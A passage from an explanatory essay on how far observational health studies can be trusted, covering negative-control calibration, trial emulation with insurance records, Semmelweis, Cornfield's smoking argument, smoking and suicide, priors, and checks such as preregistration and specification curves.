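They also applied the correction to estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 published studies. Of these estimates, 82% were statistically significant. If the biases in these studies average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.25, only 38% would remain significant, so at least 54% of the significant findings would lose significance. With the largest bias they considered, 14% of the estimates would remain significant. But they assumed these biases rather than measuring them in these studies, and a finding that loses significance may still be true. *Towards Honest Evidence from Observational Studies* (Hripcsak, Madigan and colleagues, 2019)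 later reported that 85% of 29,982 published estimates had p-values below 0.05, so the share of significant estimates had not fallen.

### Newer tests and objections

Some of the same researchers later tested 28 versions of five designs on four large health databases. They used 200 negative controls and created effects of known size by adding simulated cases of illness to the data. In most settings, only about half of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

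One negative control paired the painkiller diclofenac with ingrown toenails. A case-control analysis of people with joint pain gave an odds ratio of 1.64 (interval 1.59 to 1.68). A cohort analysis compared diclofenac users with matched users of celecoxib, another painkiller, and gave a ratio of 1.08 (interval 0.99 to 1.19). An unwary reader would probably trust the first result more because it is more precise.

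The same design can do well in one setting and badly in another. The self-controlled design produced false positives for 72% of the drugs in 2014, but was among the best performers in the larger test. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) found that, for vaccines, its error rate was close to 5% even before calibration, unlike that of a design that compared vaccinated people with historical rates of illness.

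*Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) argues that calibration depends on the biases following a bell curve whose mean and spread the analyst can estimate correctly. In its simulations, mild departures from this made the calibrated test too strict, and severe ones made it too lenient. Calibration also made the test miss many more real effects, a drawback that Schuemie and colleagues had predicted. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* simulated several kinds of bias and found that calibrated confidence intervals usually contained the true value more often than uncalibrated ones, with the best results for unmeasured confounding.

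The negative controls must also be subject to the same biases as the exposure of interest. Schuemie and colleagues note that other foods would be good controls for a study of diet, but the last digit of a person's zip code would not, because nothing confounds it. In the drug studies, a negative control can never be an illness that the drug is meant to treat, so these error rates apply to side effects and may not apply to benefits.

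### Claims that later went to trial

Randomised trials that test earlier observational claims provide another measure of the error rate. In 2011 the statisticians Stanley Young and Alan Karr found 12 articles reporting trials of 52 such claims (recounted in Young and Miller, 2014, *Are Medical Articles True on Health, Disease?*). The trials confirmed none of the 52, and in five cases they found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If the treatments did nothing, chance would produce only one or two such reversals, so a few of the treatments probably did harm. Beta-carotene pills, for example, raised the risk of lung cancer in smokers.

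*Seeing is believing or is it* (2013), from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, describes the count as informal. The selection was also narrow. The trials tested vitamins and other supplements, low-fat diets and hormone therapy, and two trials supplied 24 of the 52 claims. If the claims were independent, confirming none of the 52 would rule out a true confirmation rate above about 6%. But claims tested on the same patients are not independent. Counting each trial once gives 0 out of 12, which is compatible with a rate as high as 22%.

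In 2005 Ioannidis checked whether later research supported the findings of highly cited clinical studies. It supported 19 of the 28 retested randomised trials, but only one of six observational studies. The other five had reported p-values between 0.0001 and 0.015, so a stricter threshold would not have excluded all of them. Six studies are too few to give a useful rate, since one success in six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%. Highly cited early findings are also especially likely to be exaggerated.

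*Results of Observational Studies* (Tai, Grey and Bolland, 2014) avoided picking individual claims by reviewing papers from one project, the Nurses' Health Study, which began in 1976 and has followed more than 100,000 American women. The abstracts of 1,053 papers gave results for 2,007 possible associations between health outcomes and other variables. Of these results, 58% were statistically significant and only 22% were reports of no association. None of the abstracts mentioned how many analyses researchers had already run on the same women.

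Tai and colleagues then looked for trials of the same factors for breast cancer, heart disease and osteoporosis. They counted two results as concordant if the relative risks differed by no more than 0.15. Nine of the 48 comparisons (19%) met that criterion.

The rule does not depend on how precise the estimates are. For calcium and hip fractures, the nurses' data gave a relative risk of 1.45 and the trials gave 1.61. The confidence intervals nearly coincide, but the comparison failed because the estimates differed by 0.16. The comparison for fluoride and fractures passed because both estimates were 0.8, although the nurses' interval ran from 0.2 to 4.0.

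In some of the comparisons, the trial and the observational study also addressed different questions. In four of the failures, a trial of aspirin for preventing breast cancer was compared with studies of death or recurrence in women who already had it. The trials often tested vitamin pills, while many of the nurses' results were about vitamins in food or blood. The comparisons were also not all independent, since 20 of the 48 were about hormone therapy, often in successive papers on the same women.

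A fairer test is whether the two estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain:

*Z* = (trial estimate − observational estimate) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

The estimates are logarithms of the relative risks, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard errors. If both kinds of study were unbiased and estimated the same effect, *Z* would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Applying this formula to Tai and colleagues' published figures gives agreement in about half of the 48 comparisons, which is much better than 19% but still poor. Of the 39 results that failed the original rule, 29 made the treatment or nutrient look more beneficial than the trials did, as one would expect if healthier women were more likely to take hormones and eat well.

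### Copying trials with insurance records

Observational studies give better results when researchers design them to match a specific trial. In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of a randomised trial and then follow it as closely as existing records allow. This avoids some errors other than confounding. Finke cites studies that seemed to show that statins, which lower cholesterol, protect against cancer. Those studies classified people by how long they eventually took the drug, so anyone counted as a long-term user must have stayed free of cancer long enough to become one. An emulation with 733,804 people, which did not classify them by later behaviour, found no protection.

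The largest test of this approach is the RCT-DUPLICATE project. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's attempts to reproduce 32 drug trials with American insurance claims. The project judged agreement in several ways. The definitions here come from *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes*, a 2025 study that used the same measures. Statistical agreement means that the confidence intervals of both estimates lie entirely on the same side of no effect. Estimate agreement means that the emulation's estimate falls inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. Standardised difference agreement means that *Z*, as defined above, is between −1.96 and 1.96.

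| Measure | All 32 trials | 16 closest emulations | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agreement | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate agreement | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference agreement | 75% | 88% | 69% |
| Correlation between the estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

Even a perfect emulation would not agree with its trial 100% of the time. If someone repeated a trial exactly, with the same number of patients, the second estimate would fall inside the first trial's 95% confidence interval only about 83% of the time. The closest emulations therefore did about as well as a second trial might have.

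But the project chose trials that looked possible to copy, with treatments and outcomes that insurers record. It also separated the closest emulations from the rest only after the results were known. Thirty of the 32 trials had already finished, so the analysts could have known what results to expect, although they registered their protocols in advance to limit the influence of that knowledge.

*Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, an exploratory follow-up, traced most of the excess disagreement to three features of the trials. Some started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims don't record individual drugs. Some made patients stop drugs they were already taking, which doctors seldom do in ordinary practice. Others tested drugs that take a long time to work, which patients outside trials often stop taking too early. If these differences are responsible,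 many of the emulations that disagreed with their trials were correct answers to slightly different questions. But searching for explanations across only about 30 pairs of results can also turn up some that fit by chance.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found standardised difference agreement in 79% of comparisons and estimate agreement in 69%. A July 2026 correction fixed data errors and removed one comparison, which changed the results slightly.

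Trial results have been harder to reproduce for cancer treatments. *Target trial emulation in oncology*, also from 2026, found that only 9 of 21 emulations met the criteria for both statistical and estimate agreement. Those nine typically reproduced 80% of the trial's eligibility rules, compared with 52% for the others. Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, tried to reproduce 141 trials using a national cancer registry. Depending on the method of analysis, as few as 56% of the survival results matched. Doctors choose cancer treatments partly by how ill the patient is, and a registry may record that poorly.

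Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that "emulation" is too strong a word. Planning a hypothetical trial helps researchers avoid design errors, but they still can't assign treatments at random or keep patients from knowing what they are taking.

### Small differences on average

Pooled comparisons across many medical topics look more reassuring. In a review by Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues, effect estimates from observational studies and randomized trials differed by only 8% on average, and the confidence interval included no difference. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues updated that review in 2024 (*Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*) and again found little or no average difference.

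Individual studies can be unreliable even when their average bias is near zero. The cohort design that Schuemie and colleagues tested had almost no average bias, yet gave a false positive for half the drugs. In another set of 74 comparisons between observational studies and trials, the estimates pointed in opposite directions 41% of the time. Many of those disagreements could be due to chance, because effects close to zero easily change sign. But the estimates differed significantly in 20% of the comparisons, four times the expected rate.

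The order in which the studies appear may also matter. Lars Hemkens and colleagues looked only at observational studies published before the corresponding trials, when nobody knew what the trials would find. In 16 comparisons, the odds ratios for death were on average 31% higher in the trials, so the observational studies had made the treatments look too good. Part of that gap may arise because Hemkens and colleagues arranged every comparison so that the observational study showed a benefit. Jessica Franklin and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that this favours observational estimates exaggerated by chance, so the trials would look less favourable even if neither kind of study were biased.

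### Why the rates differ so much

About half of the nurses' results agreed with trials, compared with 75% of the RCT-DUPLICATE emulations, on the one measure that can be applied to both. The questions were very different. A doctor's choice between two similar drugs often depends on habit or on what an insurer will pay for. Both groups of patients have the same illness, and the records show when treatment began. People who take vitamins or eat less fat choose to do so themselves, often over decades, and they differ from others in income, exercise and much else. Questionnaires measure both diet and these confounders imprecisely.

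Comparing users of similar drugs can reduce false findings. Diclofenac's false link with ingrown toenails nearly disappeared when its users were compared with celecoxib users, although the two analyses also differed in other ways.

The hypotheses also differ in how likely they are to be true. A drug usually reaches a large trial only after laboratory work and smaller trials have suggested that it works, so many of the effects that emulators look for are real. An open search through diets and habits includes many more false hypotheses, and a method that reproduces real effects can still be bad at rejecting false ones.

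Ioannidis's formula shows how strongly the share of significant findings that are true depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true and how often the false ones give significant results. If half the hypotheses in a set of drug comparisons are true, studies have 80% power, and 10% of the false hypotheses give significant results, then 89% of the significant findings are true. If researchers searching for dietary causes test one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, with the same power, and half of the false ones give significant results, as in the cohort design, then only 14% of the significant findings are true. If only one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, the figure falls to 0.16%.

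## What if the unlikely claim is true?

If only one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, someone who rejects them all will be right 99.9% of the time but will never discover anything. Doctors have rejected true claims because they seemed absurd, and some of those mistakes led to many deaths.

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. They include how strong the association is, whether different kinds of study find it, and whether larger doses have larger effects. Hill also included biological plausibility, but called it "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time.

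Hill's best example comes from a nineteenth-century prize essay on the fallacies of statistics. To illustrate an absurd inference, the essayist imagined a traveller who caught typhus on an emigrant ship and blamed the other passengers' vermin for it. Body lice do spread typhus. Similarly, when Percival Pott noticed in the eighteenth century that chimney sweeps often got cancer of the scrotum, no known biology could support or refute the idea that soot was the cause.

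A claim can be convincing even when its mechanism is unknown. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a Welsh nickel refinery, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national rates. Another 11 died of nasal sinus cancer, when even one death would have been surprising. The excess occurred only among men who worked in the chemical processes and had joined before the refinery changed its methods in 1923. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call the refinery dangerous.

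Hill did think that a causal claim should not seriously conflict with well-established facts about the disease. As a proposed cause, nickel refining passes that test, unlike star signs. But people can easily mistake a gap in their knowledge for a conflict with established facts.

### Childbed fever in Vienna

In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis worked at a Vienna maternity hospital with two clinics. Doctors and medical students staffed the first, and midwives the second. The hospital assigned women to a clinic by the day of the week, so the two groups of mothers should have been similar.

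Between July 1840 and October 1846, childbed fever killed 2,117 of 18,793 women in the first clinic, or 11.3%, according to *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* reports that the death rate in the second clinic stayed around 3 to 4%. An official commission blamed foreign students, poor ventilation and dirty linen, among other things.

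In 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after cutting a finger during an autopsy, and his body showed the same signs of disease as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaveric matter" from the autopsy room to women in labour. That spring he made everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 the death rate for the two clinics combined was 1.3%.

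The first clinic's death rate had already fallen to 4.9% between November 1846 and March 1847, before the hand-washing began, and a critic could have cited this against Semmelweis. But his monthly figures show that the rate climbed back to about 15% in April and May, then averaged about 3% for the rest of the year. The hospital's older records also fit his explanation. From 1784 to 1822 the death rate was typically 0.8%. It rose after the hospital introduced pathological anatomy in 1823, and reached 12.1% in 1842.

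Some doctors accepted the evidence. An 1852 journal notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, called it "overwhelming". Many other doctors did not accept it. They attributed childbed fever to bad air or to the patient's constitution, and knew of nothing carried on hands that could kill in such small amounts. The theory also implied that doctors had been killing their patients.

*The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* partly blames the way the claim was first published. The first results covered only seven months, and in three of those the death rate had risen again. They came with the theory about corpses, which was too narrow because living patients can also pass on the infection.

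Semmelweis's critics had reasonable grounds to doubt his theory, but the claim that hand-washing prevented deaths did not depend on that theory. Their mistake was to let a doubtful explanation count against good evidence for the effect. This is the opposite of Lazic's "ultimate issue" error, which is to treat good evidence for an effect as good evidence for one explanation of it.

### Smoking and lung cancer

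By the late 1950s, nineteen studies had found that lung cancer was more common among smokers. Ronald Fisher, who had developed the theory of randomised experiments, accepted the association but not the conclusion that smoking caused the cancer. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he called the later studies "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". Nobody could assign teenagers at random to smoke, so two other explanations for the association remained possible.

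One explanation for the link between smoking and lung cancer was that early lung cancer leads people to smoke. The disease develops over years, with slight chronic inflammation, and people often reach for a cigarette when something irritates them. Fisher preferred the explanation that the same genes lead people both to smoke and to get cancer. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, and it seemed likely that cigarette smokers, pipe smokers and non-smokers also differ genetically.

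Fisher had evidence that seemed to count against smoking as a cause of lung cancer. In the first large British study, by Hill and Richard Doll, patients with lung cancer were less likely than other patients to say that they inhaled. Lung cancer was also increasing faster among men than among women, although smoking had increased much more among women. A good answer to the second point is that lung cancer takes decades to develop, and women's death rates did rise steeply later. On the first point, Hill and Doll suspected that the patients had not understood the question about inhaling. Fisher was unimpressed and complained that they left the question out of their next study, of 40,000 doctors.

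The reply to the genetic explanation came from Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors in 1959. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, argued that the excess risk among smokers was too large for a confounder to explain. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden trait X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. A share *p*₁ of smokers have X, and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers. The cancer rate among smokers, divided by the rate among non-smokers, is then:

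(1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1))

If smoking has no effect on lung cancer, but a factor X multiplies the risk by *r* and is present in a fraction *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller fraction *p*₀ of non-smokers, then the ratio of smokers' cancer rate to non-smokers' stays below *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *r* is. The ratio also can't exceed *r*, and equals it only if every smoker has X and no non-smoker does. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. To explain this, X would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold.

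In practice, X would have to exceed at least one of these minimums by a wide margin. If 5% of non-smokers have X, the share of smokers who must have it is:

| X multiplies the risk by | To explain a ninefold risk | To explain a risk 1.3 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | impossible | 37% |
| 3 | impossible | 22% |
| 10 | impossible | 10% |
| 20 | 87% | 8% |
| 50 | 61% | 7% |

Many ordinary traits could account for a ratio of 1.3. Heavy drinking, poverty or poor diet might triple the risk of a disease and be found in 22% of one group and 5% of another. A researcher who finds a ratio of 1.3 therefore can't dismiss an unnamed confounder, because there are probably several that are strong enough. (The E-value, a more recent statistic, summarises how strong a confounder would have to be.)

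To explain the ninefold risk, X would have to be one of the strongest causes of cancer ever found and also almost a marker of being a smoker. It would also have to increase with the number of cigarettes smoked. Hill reported that among British doctors, the lung cancer death rate was 8 times the non-smokers' rate for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 20 times for 15 to 24, and 32 times for 25 or more. He thought such a trait should be easy to detect, and that if nobody could name one, people were entitled to reject the "armchair critic" who says only that it might exist.

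Fisher was right that genes play some part. Geneticists have since found a variant that is more common both among heavy smokers and among people with lung cancer. But each copy adds only about one cigarette a day to a smoker's consumption and raises the risk of lung cancer by about 30%, which is far too little to produce a ninefold difference.

Cornfield's calculation deals only with confounding, so other objections had to be answered separately. The statistician Joseph Berkson suggested that the studies following people over time had happened to recruit unusually healthy non-smokers. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, explains how Cornfield and colleagues tested this. If Berkson was right, the difference between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk as the studies went on and the non-smokers' initial advantage wore off, but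 it grew.

A claim can be true even if the ratio is small. In the same lecture, Hill noted that smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, and that diet or lack of exercise might explain much of the difference. Smoking does cause heart disease, but a ratio of two was not enough to prove it.

### Smoking and suicide

Smokers are also more likely to kill themselves. *Smoking and Neuropsychiatric Disease* cites a pooled analysis of 15 studies that followed 1.4 million people, in which current smokers had 1.81 times the suicide rate of people who had never smoked. In 1992 George Davey Smith, Andrew Phillips and James Neaton used this association as an example of a false effect that survives adjustment. They found that smoking predicted being murdered about as well as it predicted suicide. Smoking presumably doesn't cause people to be murdered, so smokers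 must differ from non-smokers in other ways that affect violent death.

Alcohol is an obvious possible confounder of the link between smoking and suicide. In *Mortality in relation to smoking*, Doll, Peto and colleagues (1994) followed 34,439 male British doctors for 40 years and found higher suicide rates among the smokers. The smokers also died of cirrhosis five times as often as the non-smokers. Doll and colleagues thought that drinking and personality might explain both differences. The cirrhosis result suggests that even a fivefold ratio can be largely due to confounding if the confounder is a powerful cause and closely tied to the exposure.

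Swedish records provided a more direct test. In 1969 and 1970, 49,323 young men answered questions about smoking, drinking and mental health when they reported for military service. Over the next 13 years, those who had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day had three times non-smokers' odds of suicide. In 2003 researchers reported that adjusting for heavy drinking, drug use, psychiatric diagnoses, emotional control and other characteristics reduced the odds ratio to 0.98, or almost no difference. The 95% confidence interval was 0.53 to 1.82, so a moderate effect remained possible. If smoking had already harmed some of the men's mental health before conscription, the adjustment would also have removed part of a real effect.

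Other researchers have found an association between smoking and suicide that adjustment did not remove. *Independent Association of Chronic Smoking and Abstinence With Suicide* (Balbuena and Tempier, 2015) compared 989 Americans who had killed themselves with 3,125 who had died by accident or homicide. All had smoked at some time. If smoking were only a sign of a reckless or troubled life, the two groups should have had similar smoking histories. But the odds of being in the suicide group were 2.3 times as high for men who had smoked for more than 40 years as for men who had smoked for ten years or less, and only 0.37 times as high for men who had quit as for men who had not. Women showed no such pattern. The information came from relatives, and men may find it easier to quit when their lives are going well.

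Tobacco taxes offer a way round that problem, because a state's tax rate does not depend on any one smoker's state of mind. *Probing the smoking-suicide association* (Grucza, Plunk and colleagues, 2014) compared American states from 1990 to 2004 and found that suicide became less common where tobacco taxes rose and smoking bans became stricter. The association was strongest among the groups most likely to smoke, as expected if less smoking was the reason. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that each extra dollar of tax was associated with 11% lower odds of suicide (95% interval 7 to 13%).

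That figure looks too large. About a quarter of American adults smoked in the 1990s. Even if smoking caused the entire 81% excess, and people who quit lost their extra risk at once, the share of adults who smoke would have to drop from 25% to about 9% for suicides to fall by 11%. Far fewer people than that quit because of a one-dollar tax. Unless such taxes mainly affect people already at high risk of suicide, most of the apparent benefit probably came from other differences between the states.

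The same doubt applies to the evidence from South Korea, which raised tobacco prices by 80% in 2015. *Suicide mortality following the implementation of tobacco packaging and pricing policies* reports an immediate 20% drop in suicides. But suicide was already declining there, and the study didn't compare South Korea with any other country.

Genetic studies have not settled the question either. Harrison, Munafò and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the effect of smoking on suicidal ideation and attempts*, used data from UK Biobank, a large health database. People who had ever smoked had about twice the odds of having attempted suicide. But when the researchers looked at genetic variants that incline people to smoke more over their lifetimes, they found "no clear evidence for a causal effect".

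But their estimate was very imprecise, because the variants explained only 0.17% of the differences in smoking. The paper labels the results odds ratios, but odds ratios can't be negative, and the intervals include negative numbers. The method they used estimates differences in probability. If that is what the results show, one extra point on the lifetime smoking score changed the chance of a suicide attempt by anything from −0.3 to +11 percentage points, in a sample where only 2% had attempted suicide. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. Variants that incline people to start smoking did predict suicide attempts, but they also predicted risk-taking, so they may affect suicide other than through smoking. A later genetic study, *The shared genetic architecture of suicidal behaviour and psychiatric disorders*, found 24% higher odds of a suicide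 attempt (p = 0.026) but no effect on suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The comparison with murder showed that the usual method produces a false effect of about the right size. It could not show that the true effect is zero, and smoking may still cause some suicides. Two of the three researchers who made this comparison in 1992 had also suspected that confounding explained the link between smoking and cervical cancer, but that link turned out to be causal. With a ratio near two, neither side could win the argument the way Cornfield did.

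### Where priors come from

The amount of evidence a claim needs depends heavily on its prior, so the source of the prior matters. Thompson and Radell (2021), in *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, suggest basing the prior on earlier data if there are any, and otherwise on theory.

The most objective source for a claim's prior probability is the base rate, the share of similar claims that have turned out to be true. In *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, Vandenbroucke (2008) puts the chance that a given genetic variant helps to explain a given disease at about one in 100,000, and the chance that a new treatment entering a large randomised trial works at about one in two.

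Researchers can still discover true effects when the base rate is very low. With a prior of one in 100,000, a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, only about one significant result in 6,000 would be true. But geneticists use a threshold of 0.00000005, at which more than 99% would be true. The strict threshold works because people inherit their genes almost at random, which limits confounding. In a study of diet or personality, the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit of a stricter threshold.

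It is often unclear which claims count as similar. In 1950, a doubter could have compared smoking with other common habits, few of which were known to cause cancer, and chosen a low prior. Someone else could have compared it with other exposures to the products of burning, such as the soot that Pott had linked to cancer in chimney sweeps, and chosen a fairly high one. When the choice of comparison makes that much difference, it is better to try both priors than to defend one.

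The size of comparable effects also gives good reason to doubt Kanazawa's 8-point excess of daughters among beautiful parents and the 11% fall in suicides for each dollar of tax. But the ninefold risk of lung cancer among smokers is also far outside the usual range for a common habit, and it was real. A sensible prior therefore gives very large effects a low probability, but not one as close to zero as a narrow bell curve would.

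A known mechanism can also raise the prior, provided there is independent evidence for it. By 1965 researchers had produced skin cancer in animals with substances from cigarette smoke and found abnormal cells in the airways of smokers. Those studies could have come out the other way. Hill thought the findings greatly strengthened the case that smoking causes lung cancer, although he would have accepted it without them.

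A story about how something might work is much weaker evidence. In *Plausibility vs. probability, prior distributions, and the garden of forking paths*, Gelman discusses an experiment in which students walked more slowly after reading words about old age. This result seems plausible because the words might make students feel old, but the opposite would have been plausible too, because the words might remind them that they are young. The effect might also depend on whether they like old people, or on their age, politics or number of siblings. Gelman compares this to rolling a die four times and getting 1, 4, 3 and 6, which is an unremarkable result even though its probability was only one in 1,296. Similarly, a thousand stories can each be plausible even though most of them must be false.

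How much a plausible mechanism supports a claim depends on how often people could think of one for a false claim. Suppose that researchers can think of a mechanism for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Having a mechanism then has a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it barely raises the probability that the claim is true. Fisher's idea that early cancer makes people want to smoke shows how easily an intelligent person can find a mechanism for a causal link in the wrong direction. Grucza told Live Science, in *Anti-Smoking Policies May Also Fight Suicide*, that nicotine is "a plausible candidate" for explaining the link with suicide, because addiction might cause depression. That may be true, but it adds little to the statistical evidence until someone tests it separately.

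Unlike Semmelweis's critics, most readers seem to believe unlikely claims too easily. Thompson and Radell gave 600 people a short news article about a weight-loss therapy. Those who read that a conventional talking therapy had worked put the chance that it was effective at 69% on average. Those who read the same results for a therapy that used psychic messages put the chance at 63%. When the article explained why the psychic result was doubtful, the average fell only to 49%.

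### Discovery and evaluation

Vandenbroucke thinks arguments about unlikely claims often confuse research that tries to discover causes and explanations with research that evaluates whether a treatment helps patients. Randomised trials are best for evaluation, and reports of single odd cases are worst. He reverses this order for discovery, because new ideas usually begin with something odd that nobody planned to look for.

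He gives an example from his own work on blood clots. After the discovery of a mutation that makes clots more likely, his team went back to its data. A few patients had inherited two copies of the mutation, and almost all of them were young women on the contraceptive pill. Further analysis showed that the pill and the mutation together raise the risk much more than either does alone. A rule against unplanned subgroup analysis would have prevented this finding.

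Vandenbroucke also argues that randomised trials may owe part of their good reputation to starting with more probable ideas. This is correct, but starting with less probable ideas cannot be the main reason to distrust observational studies. When Schuemie and colleagues tested drugs thought to have no effect, half or more gave statistically significant results. That error rate doesn't depend on how probable the claims were beforehand, because it is calculated only from false ones.

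It also casts doubt on another of Vandenbroucke's arguments, that observational studies of side effects can be as valid as trials. He reasons that doctors cannot foresee a side effect, so it does not affect which drug they prescribe. That holds for an unexpected rash from an antibiotic. But many side effects are also common illnesses, and the patients who get a particular drug may already be more likely to have them.

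He argues more broadly that a researcher who pursues an unlikely idea and fails loses time and money but may still learn something, whereas a doctor who adopts a false idea can harm patients. Researchers should therefore be free to investigate improbable claims and to publish early signs that they may be true.

Researchers who evaluate treatments reply that the two stages don't stay separate. Newspapers report early findings as facts, the public becomes alarmed or hopeful, and other researchers spend public money following them up. They argue that anything that might influence policy has to meet the stricter standard. Vandenbroucke largely agrees and calls for strict evaluation "before we apply new insights to people".

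Hill was more flexible. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, because little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy. Similarly, Fisher thought it entirely rational for a smoker to quit as a precaution, but he distinguished this from a public campaign to frighten a hundred million others.

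By Hill's reasoning, the doctors in Vienna should have washed their hands even if they thought Semmelweis was almost certainly wrong. The first clinic delivered about 3,000 women a year, and hand-washing seemed to cut the death rate by about 8 percentage points. Someone who gave the claim only a 1% chance of being true should still have expected hand-washing to save two or three lives a year, and the drawbacks were sore hands and the cost of some chlorine. The same calculation would not justify using an unproven drug, because a drug that does no good may do serious harm.

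## Which checks separate a real effect from a false one?

Washing hands makes sense even if there is only a 1% chance that it helps, because it takes so little effort. When acting on a claim is expensive or risky, the claim has to be tested first, and no single check is enough. A check that detects chance results usually misses confounding, and many checks for confounding don't detect dependence.

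### Checks for chance

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes the hypothesis and the exact analysis before seeing the results. The data then cannot influence the choice of test, so a hidden search cannot distort the p-value. This works best when the data don't exist yet, as in the Transparent Psi Project. But anyone can download the NHANES files, find a strong association and then register a plan to test it, and readers couldn't tell. Registering the plan before a new round of the survey comes out, and testing it on that round, avoids this.

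Held-out data give similar protection. The researcher explores one part of the data freely, then tests the best hypotheses on a part that nobody has examined. In the Ontario data, this test eliminated 22 of the 24 star sign associations. The method works only if the two parts are independent. On one of Conley and Kelly's imaginary maps, 250 towns gave a t-statistic of −3.8 for pure noise. If a researcher had split those towns at random, each half would have given about −2.7, because every town in one half has neighbours in the other. Exploring the west of the map and testing on the east would be a better check.

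For data that everyone has already seen, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson devised the specification curve:

1. List every reasonable way to test the claim, with all the defensible choices of outcome, control variables and exclusions.
2. Run all of these analyses and line up the estimates from lowest to highest.
3. Shuffle the supposed cause among the people in the data, which removes any real effect, and run all the analyses again. Repeat this several hundred times.
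4. Compare the real curve with the shuffled ones. If 60 of 100 analyses are significant in the real data, and the shuffled data hardly ever give more than ten, a lucky choice of analysis is not the explanation.

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski applied this method to surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers. More screen time was associated with slightly lower well-being, but explained at most 0.4% of the variation in it. The association was nearly as negative for regularly eating potatoes, and more negative for wearing glasses. An association can therefore hold up across thousands of analyses without being causal. An analyst who tried every combination of the Coronary Drug Project's 40 initial characteristics would probably have found that the placebo appeared to save lives in nearly all of them. The result also depends on which analyses the researcher considers reasonable, and poor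 ones can outnumber good ones.

A simpler proposal, made in 2018 by Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors, is to lower the p-value threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and call results between the two "suggestive". By the Sellke limit, this raises the largest possible Bayes factor at the threshold from 2.5 to 14. If researchers test one true hypothesis for every ten false ones with 80% power, the stricter threshold raises the share of significant findings that are true from 62% to 94%. Keeping the power at 80% requires about 70% more participants. Without them, power falls to about 50%, so researchers miss about half of the real effects.

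Daniël Lakens and 87 co-authors replied that no single threshold suits every study. They wanted researchers to choose one before collecting data and to justify it by the consequences of a false alarm or a missed effect and by what they already know about the claim. Geneticists, for example, use a very strict threshold, while Hill was willing to restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence. But researchers who set their own threshold may choose a lenient one. Others would drop fixed thresholds altogether. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) instead recommends judging the size of an effect, its uncertainty and the plausibility of the assumptions behind it.

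For very unlikely claims, even a significance threshold of 0.005 is lenient. If one hypothesis in 1,000 is true and power is 80%, 86% of significant findings will be false. No threshold helps against confounding. The wage premium for pencils, for example, was 18 standard errors from zero.

### Negative controls

The pencil was a negative control, as were milk in the study of addiction and height in the study of friendship. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues, who popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010, wrote that a good negative control must have no causal link with the exposure or outcome under study and must be subject to the same biases as the variable it replaces.

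A negative control can replace the exposure, as the pencil does, or the outcome. A cholera vaccine can't prevent diarrhoea from other causes, so if vaccinated people also have less of that, they must differ from unvaccinated people in some other way. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of older people in which those who had a flu vaccine were less likely to go into hospital. The association was virtually the same before the flu season, when there was little flu to prevent, as during it, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

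A failed control like this shows that the method can produce a false effect, whereas critics could previously say only that healthier people might be more likely to get vaccinated. Anyone defending the original result now has to explain why the method found an effect where there was none.

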